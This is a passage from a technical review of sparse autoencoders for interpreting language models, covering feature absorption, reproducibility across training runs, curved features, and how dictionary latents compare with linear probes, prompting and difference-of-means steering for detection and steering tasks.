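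Searching throughout training did not solve the problem at scale, however. The classical method's recovery score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, the classical method still averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification tasks, against 94.6% for TopK. But those tasks don't test new combinations of features. Dictionaries for large models have millions of latents, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes finding search methods that work at that size as an open question.

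*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only when the encoder returns an optimal sparse code for every activation vector. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even an optimal code may not consist of the features a researcher was looking for.

### What the error contains

The discussion so far has assumed that features are single directions and has covered whether training can find them. In a real model, part of each activation vector may not come from single-direction features. This could be why Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 left some variance unexplained no matter how large the dictionary was.

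This remainder would matter less if it were only noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the reconstruction error and over 90% of the variation in its length. Predictability alone does not prove that the error contains missing features. For example, if a dictionary made every vector 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the vector and therefore perfectly predictable.

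Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that some activation vectors are hard to write as a short sum of directions, whatever the size of the dictionary. A better search for the latent activations reduced the unpredictable part of the error only slightly, so the encoder was not the main cause of that part.

### Circles and curves

Some features appear to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) grouped latents with similar decoder directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week, or the months, lie in order around a circle. Editing positions on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after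 Monday. A circle suits this task because Monday follows Sunday.

A circle lies in a plane, so two numbers are enough to locate each day of the week on it. A dictionary could describe the plane with a few latents that fire together in different proportions for different days. Because latent activations can't be negative, it would need at least three latents to reach every point of a circle around the baseline. It could instead use seven latents, one for each day. This is sparser, because each day then needs only one active latent instead of two.

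The seven labels would be accurate, but a list of them would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. If the decoder directions formed a perfect circle, their inner products would still contain this information, at 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

Bhalla and colleagues found that activation vectors in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B can form curves and curved surfaces, which are called manifolds. They put different values of one concept into a fixed sentence and plotted the vectors along their directions of greatest variance. Days again formed a circle, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. The vectors also varied smoothly with temperature, age and year.

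When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation vector from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly. This shows that activations between these two averages affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the curve itself, because gradually replacing a "Wednesday" direction with a separate "Thursday" direction could have the same effect.

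Bhalla and colleagues tested how dictionaries represent curved features, using artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each vector was a sum of points from a few of the shapes. TopK dictionaries with about four active latents came closest to giving each shape a small, fixed group of latents. With fewer active latents, each shape was split among unrelated latents. With more, many redundant latents fired for each point, which they call dilution.

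They also found dilution in Llama. They trained dictionaries of five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than the manifold has dimensions. For the manifold of calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that tracked the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. Together these latents preserved the curve, but examining any one of them would not reveal that the years formed a curve.

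Researchers can try to reassemble a manifold after training by identifying which latents belong to it. Comparing decoder directions, as Engels, Liao and colleagues had done, did not reliably work in Llama. It failed to separate the groups when Bhalla and colleagues tested it on the top three latents for each of three concepts. They had more success with a statistical model of which latents fire together. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, after accounting for how often each one fires and for the influence of the other latents. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other fires, as with separate latents for Monday and Tuesday.

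Groups of latents with strong positive or negative couplings matched the known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. The method also found a new manifold that seems to represent the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround, because many latents respond to several things at once, which makes the groups less distinct.

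Newer dictionaries change what a unit can represent. The subspace-aware design from 2026 gives each concept several directions, so one unit can contain the plane of a circle, and the activations within the unit can give the position on the circle. In *Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), Dooms and Gauderis use quadratic functions instead of weighted sums. For instance, x₁² + x₂² has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so a single unit can respond to the whole circle. Both designs assume something about the shape of a feature, as an ordinary dictionary does, so Lamsiyah and colleagues judge such designs by whether their units capture the distinction a researcher wants to study.

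## Do two dictionaries find the same features?

A second dictionary for the same activations should contain the same latents if those latents are the language model's own units. If they are products of the dictionary's training run, they should change with the dictionary's size, random starting weights or training text.

### Splitting and absorption

The base64 latent that became three in a larger dictionary is an example of feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case while looking for latents that track a word's first letter. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both latents detects the letter much better than one that uses either alone. This splitting does little harm because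 both latents have accurate labels and together cover the letter.

Feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word's token and compared it with the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. In every dictionary they tested, the latents detected first letters worse than the probes did.

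One latent in layer 3 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the probe detects the S there. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the general latent would. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent before zeroing it, the effect almost disappeared, so the "short" latent was carrying the first-letter information.

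They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from four perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when present. Feature A was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features were independent, a dictionary with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them. Then they made one of the rarer features, B, appear only when A did, just as "short" appears only when "starts with S" does. A's latent stopped firing whenever B was present, and B's latent pointed in the direction A + B.

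The training loss rewards this change. A and B occur together in 5% of inputs, and A occurs alone in 20%. With a separate latent for each feature, the average total activation is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

If one latent of length 1 along A + B handles the joint cases, it needs an activation of √2, and the average falls to

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25, and the reconstruction is perfect either way. The encoder can keep A's latent off when A and B occur together by giving B a weight of −1, so that the reading becomes 1 − 1 = 0. If B could occur without A, the combined latent would add A even when it was absent, and absorption would make the reconstruction worse.

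To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe detects the letter but none of the letter's latents fire. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents together represent the letter in its place. Absorption matters most when someone wants to find every instance of a behaviour. For example, an accurately labelled deception latent could still miss the kinds of deception that narrower latents have absorbed.

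### Do larger dictionaries reach the smallest units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test whether larger dictionaries come closer to being canonical, they moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching.

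Adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one sometimes improves the reconstruction, because the smaller dictionary lacked that information. In other cases it makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information is now included twice. Leask and colleagues could mostly predict the result from the latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, adding the latent tended to help when this similarity was below about 0.7. They turned a dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288 by adding the new latents and swapping the overlapping ones.

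Some of the overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a combined "red triangle" latent would resemble separate latents for "red" and "triangle". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These directions resembled latents from smaller dictionaries.

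This shows that the larger dictionary's directions have parts in common, but not which parts the language model uses. Absorption could produce the same result. If "Einstein" always implies "scientist", the Einstein latent can include the scientist direction even when the model has a separate feature for each. Latents can also be similar because the model itself uses several directions for one concept in different roles (echo features). Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes for each task.

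### The same data with different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

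Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others.

Shared latents had better label scores on average, but some unshared latents also scored well. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

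When a latent in one dictionary has no match in another, the second dictionary may lack that information or may divide it among its latents differently. Suppose one run covers a plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another run uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reach every point in the plane with non-negative activations. But the closest directions from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no latents match.

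In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable ones fired less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing a random set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

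The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent). The subspace from one run fitted the unstable latents of another run well. But its effective dimension was about 60% of that of the full space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence of similarity between runs by training a classifier to recognise unstable directions in one run. It worked nearly as well on other runs.

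Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that a shared subspace can cause instability. In artificial data with 32 dimensions, they gave 80 features unrelated directions and put another 20 in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has the same cause.

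Stability also helps distinguish trained models from random ones, which label scores often fail to do. Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents for a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Does more data help?

More training reduced the unstable share in GPT-2, but only to about 8%, where it levelled off by 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare dictionaries trained on less data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. At 25 million tokens, the reconstruction was already very close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary even though only 17% of latents matched, so a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that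 the latents are reproducible.

These dictionaries may also have had the same starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matching latents, and in two of them the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. With different starting weights, the shares would probably be lower. Ghosh and colleagues proved that two dictionaries converge on the same directions as the data increase if the loss has only one best set of directions and training finds it. Nobody knows whether either condition holds for a real language model.

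### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that real units can exist even though dictionaries differ. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with at most K features active at once, and they call these features atoms. If the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any other dictionary needs at least K active latents to describe some of the vectors. A dictionary with fewer latents than atoms would need at least 2K for some vectors.

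Real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, so the theory also has to explain what they learn. Peng and colleagues call their answer the recovery principle. Rank the atoms by prevalence, the share of inputs in which each is present. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of atom i, and T(m) the total prevalence of all atoms ranked below the first m. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

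pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers a longer run of atoms from the top of the ranking. The theorem requires the right number of active latents and a loss close to the best possible. It also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur without each other.

The guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m and the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, so making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number covered. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

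The theory makes three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should have latents for both a general feature and its special cases, even if a medium-sized one has lost the general latent.

For the third prediction, Peng and colleagues proved a separate version of the theorem that allows one feature to imply another.

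They tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Their TopK dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 latents, with 32 active in the smallest and 128 in the largest. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

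For the third prediction, they looked for the single latent that best detected each category in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, places and species. Average performance at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. As predicted, some general latents disappeared and then came back in larger dictionaries. With 512 latents, Gemini's latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 latents, because a separate "ab" latent fired instead, and rose to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries also had 128 active latents, so the limit on active latents was probably the main cause.

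This theory avoids absorption partly because of its assumptions about feature strengths. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, A and B always had strength 1. Peng and colleagues allow B, the specific feature, to be stronger than A, the general one. If B has strength 1 and A has strength 0.4, a latent along A + B that gives the right amount of B adds 0.6 too much of A. A's own latent can't subtract the excess, because its activation can't be negative. Peng and colleagues' loss also has no penalty for activity, so using fewer active latents than the limit doesn't in itself lower the loss.

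### How much of the disagreement is real?

Much of it comes from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The table shows how many latents have a match when only the seed changes.

| Study and model | Latents | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
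| Peng and colleagues, Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

At 32,768 latents, the shares are 54.5% and 42%, a much smaller gap than the headline results suggest. For Gemini, the share of latents that matched fell as the dictionaries grew, but the number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. This fits the recovery principle if every run finds the common atoms and the remaining latents divide up the rarer ones differently. Consistent with this, latents that fire more often were more likely to match in all three studies, although Paulo and Belrose also found many exceptions.

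The matching rules explain less of the gap. All three studies used a similarity threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results whether or not they required one-to-one pairs, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match, which may account for part of the remaining gap. When Peng and colleagues compared the latents' activations instead of their directions, the share of Gemini's 4,096 latents with matches in every larger dictionary fell from 73% to 60%.

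The choice of model may matter more, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors. A vector for a whole text may contain less information about word fragments and punctuation, which were common among GPT-2's unstable latents. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

A match between two runs also doesn't prove a latent is an atom, because both runs could produce the same error. In the earlier experiment with two colours and two shapes, the dictionaries consistently learned the diagonals instead of the true features. In GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, compared with 10% for TopK at a similar sparsity, but the L1 penalty encourages absorption.

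Increasing the number of active latents can reduce splitting but make a dictionary less reproducible. Raising it restored the general "a" latent in Gemini's smaller dictionaries. But when the number rose from 32 to 128, the share of the 4,096 directions with matches in every larger dictionary also fell from 73% to 59%. In GPT-2's TopK dictionaries, 5% of latents were unstable with 32 active and 12% with 80 active.

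### Does Matryoshka training reduce absorption?

Matryoshka dictionaries, whose first latents have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, had the best absorption scores in SAEBench at the usual levels of sparsity. But the nesting protects a general latent only from absorption by narrower latents in later groups. If the latents for "starts with S" and "short" are both in the first group, the S latent can still fail to fire on "short". Cao and colleagues say this design only partly solves absorption. In their own design, a narrow latent can fire only when the general latent assigned to it also fires, which rules out absorption within that pair.

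Ghosh and colleagues found that adding training tokens did not steadily reduce absorption, and dictionaries trained on less data often scored better than those trained on 500 million tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest that large ordinary dictionaries with enough active latents could reduce the need for special designs. This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider dictionaries had more absorption, but Peng and colleagues increased the number of active latents along with the width. Researchers could settle the question by measuring absorption in residual-stream dictionaries while increasing both width and active latents.

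## Does it beat simpler methods at detecting and steering?

A dictionary can be useful even if its latents are not the units the model itself uses. An engineer who wants to detect harmful requests, or to make a model reply in French, mainly needs to know whether a latent works better than the alternatives, several of which take very little compute.

The methods require different information. A linear probe and a difference of means both need labelled examples. The difference of means is the average activation vector on examples that contain a concept minus the average on examples that don't. Researchers detect the concept by taking the inner product of this difference with a new activation vector, and steer by adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. Prompting needs only a description of the concept. Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, but someone then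 has to pick a latent, either by reading its description or by trying it on labelled examples.

### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder latents with classifiers trained on raw activation vectors, using the same labelled examples for both. The 113 yes-or-no tasks include recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence implies another. The activations come mainly from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary probe is a linear classifier on 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing. The classifiers on raw activations include logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and four other standard methods, including a small neural network.

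If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that can use only a few of them should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in the training data. This should matter most when the training data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested four conditions: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, up to half of the labels flipped at random, and test data that differ from the training data.

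Dictionary probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions. In the first two, the researchers used validation data to choose one method for each task, then measured whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved the final result. Reporting the best test score from a large set of dictionary probes would have overstated their performance. In the other two conditions, validation data would have been a misleading guide for choosing a method, so the researchers compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. With plentiful, balanced data, dictionary probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them as an option slightly lowered the average score.

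One latent failed even though its label was accurate. A single latent for mentions of living rooms recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent did fire in many languages, but an engineer could not tell from the two labels which latent would work across languages.

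Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which latents beat the competing probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but those probes still used only the last token. The share dropped to 8.7% when they added a probe on raw activations that learns which tokens to weight most.

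Newer designs might do better. Across eight designs, probing scores rose slightly with the year of publication, though not significantly. The researchers' post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* leaves open the possibility that some future form of the method will be useful.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting when a user wants something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, text added to get around a model's refusal. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and different types of harmless requests that look harmful.

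Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction, which let the probes use every latent at once. These probes still did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes on the original vectors, so the small number of latents was not the only problem. Some of the information that helps to recognise harmful intent must have been in the reconstruction error. This result contributed to the team's decision to work less on dictionaries.

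Discussing the post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not do better in this comparison, because he saw little reason to expect classifiers to generalise better when they use fewer concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap implied that the dictionary lacked the right concept. The reconstruction result supports this reply, because that result doesn't depend on using few concepts.

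Marks thought it would be fairer to let people read the labels and exclude irrelevant latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar: they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted test data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, which was small compared with the loss the shift had caused.

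### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

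| Method | Information about the concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 72 texts with the concept | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 72 texts with the concept | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 144 labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | Description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
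| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 144 labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoReFT and LoRA train a small addition to the model and leave its original weights fixed. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example texts.

Latents did worse at detection mainly because their descriptions were bad. Choosing the latent with the same labelled texts as the other methods raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so detection on these texts did not require much understanding of what the model represents.

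With labels, the steering score fell slightly. The gap between detection and steering is wider for the linear probe, which has one of the best detection scores in the table but the lowest steering score. This fits the earlier distinction between the direction used to read a feature and the one used to write it.

For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

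3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Two replies in a later study, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), show this. With a latent for alcohol switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. With a latent for China switched on, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That reply said plenty about China but scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

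Strong steering tends to fail in this second way. In AxBench, every method followed instructions less well as the researchers increased the strength.

### What the reply to AxBench changed

Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the latents scored poorly partly because their descriptions were poor. Jørgensen and Hansen followed up by choosing latents and labels together. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent predicted each tag, using the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

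On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and these scored about as badly as AxBench had reported. AxBench's measurement was therefore sound, and the improvement came from the new choice of latents and labels. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when the judge used their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so the choice of latents helped independently of the new labels.

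The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts and from different layers, and nobody retrained it on the new concepts. Prompting did clearly better on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because simple topics are easier to follow, so LoRA might have improved too. Prompting still beat the latents, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

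Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench hurt its latents' results by using one steering strength for all of them, but AxBench describes choosing the strength separately for every concept. A more important difference is that AxBench fixed the concept first and then used whichever latent was supposed to match it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent. Their results show that dictionaries contain some latents that steer well, but an engineer who needs a particular concept may still find no such latent for it. Their procedure also did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

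### Steering the language of a reply

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of what the dictionary adds, because it computes a difference of means in two ways from the same amount of text. One version subtracts average activation vectors, while the other subtracts average latent activations and decodes the result. The task is to make Llama 3.1 8B answer 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the reply is in the right language and how relevant it is.

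The version using raw activations scored 84.5 and the one using latents scored 42.3. They differed mostly in the language, which was right 83.5% of the time with raw activations and 29.5% with latents.

The equation from the section on editing latents, h = b + Dz + e, shows what could cause this. Average it over the texts in each of two languages and subtract:

h̄₁ − h̄₂ = D(z̄₁ − z̄₂) + (ē₁ − ē₂)

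The left side is the raw difference of means, and the first term on the right is the direction the latent version adds. At the same layer, the two methods can therefore differ only in the length of the vector they add and in the last term, the part of the language difference that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

However, the raw version steered at layer 20 and the latent version at layer 25, although a dictionary for layer 20 was available. The steering strength is also unclear, because the paper's text gives 15 as the best value for latents but its list of settings gives 5. An edit that was too weak would also leave many replies in the wrong language. Still, the latent version scored 85.4 for Chinese and only 10.0 for Japanese, while the raw version scored 97.6 and 84.6. This pattern suggests that the dictionary reconstructs some languages much better than others, perhaps because its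 training text contained little of the languages it reconstructs poorly.

Steering with raw activations also beat prompting, which scored about 67 here. The prompts were only short instructions such as "Respond in German", whereas a language model wrote the ones in AxBench. Whether prompting wins depends on the model as well as the task. On a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, for which no dictionary was available, the same short prompts in English scored 90.2 and the difference of means scored 83.1.

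### Choosing latents that steer

If latents with clear labels were also better for steering, researchers could pick the most interpretable ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by comparing whole dictionaries. They trained 90 dictionaries, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each on the accuracy of its labels and, using AxBench's method, on steering.

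The rank correlation between the labeling and steering scores was 0.298, so in a random pair of dictionaries, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, in the sparsest dictionaries, which had about 50 active latents per token. It disappeared in dictionaries with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping only the latents that caused large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The best earlier selection rule reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on the same models. By these averages, the new rule is 13% to 41% better, less than the 52.52% they report. They also kept whichever group of latents steered best for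 each dictionary, which would by itself raise the final score.

After selection, they found no link between interpretability and steering. But they measured steering by each dictionary's percentage improvement, not its final score, and a dictionary that steers well before selection has less room for a large percentage gain. This doesn't settle whether clearly labelled latents steer better among those that pass the selection.

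In May 2026, Anthropic described a different way to predict which latents will steer the model's output, based on the later latents that each one influences. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the outputs of a model's neurons across several layers. Two of them fire on the word "green" and promote green-related words. When the model is asked to name the colour of grass, suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second latent mostly influences latents for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the question is about the code for green, suppressing that latent makes the model give the code for blue instead.

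To test whether this information helps in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing averages 0.5. With the usual descriptions, which list the passages that activate a latent and the words it promotes, it scored 0.446, hardly better than guessing. Adding the later latents improved the score to 0.355. The test was small, and Anthropic calls the work preliminary.

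### Discovering unknown concepts

Nearly all of these comparisons begin with a concept that someone has already named. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results apply only to such tasks, and that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. In discovery, researchers are looking for a concept they haven't yet identified. For example, an auditor might look for an unexpected property that biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might look for something in patients' notes that predicts their health. They can't train a linear probe for a concept they haven't thought of, because they can't collect labelled examples of it.

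The paper supports this by surveying recent successes, which it classes as discoveries. Successes alone can't show that other methods would have missed the same things, and the few direct comparisons have mixed results. Smith and colleagues used latents to quickly discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They thought they could probably have found this without a dictionary, given more time.

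Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI writing. The latent that best separated the two fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers reached the same conclusion with logistic regression by running it on other text and looking at where it responded most. They also used both methods to find sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset. On examples that a panel of three language models judged to be mislabelled, a single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

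In principle, latents have an advantage over a probe, which gives a single direction that blends everything separating two groups of texts. A dictionary divides that difference into parts that people can examine one at a time, often with descriptions already available. But a dictionary can reveal only what it has learned, and even the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs. Marks mentions an auditing exercise in which a simpler method, searching the model's training data by meaning, was a good alternative.

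When researchers have labelled examples of a known concept, a linear probe on raw activations detects it better than a sparse autoencoder does. For steering, prompting is the natural first choice, and a difference of means is a sensible option when the edit has to be made inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Once a latent has led them to a concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe, which also tests whether the latent's label was right.

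## Is a learned dictionary needed at all?

Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder before they can use it to explore a model, often on a billion or more activation vectors, and the latents they get depend partly on the autoencoder's size and random seed. A model's own neurons need no extra training and are the same for everyone who downloads the model. Researchers gave up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that giving up on them was a mistake. Anthropic had published another alternative to sparse autoencoders in May, a method that describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences.

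### A second look at the old evidence

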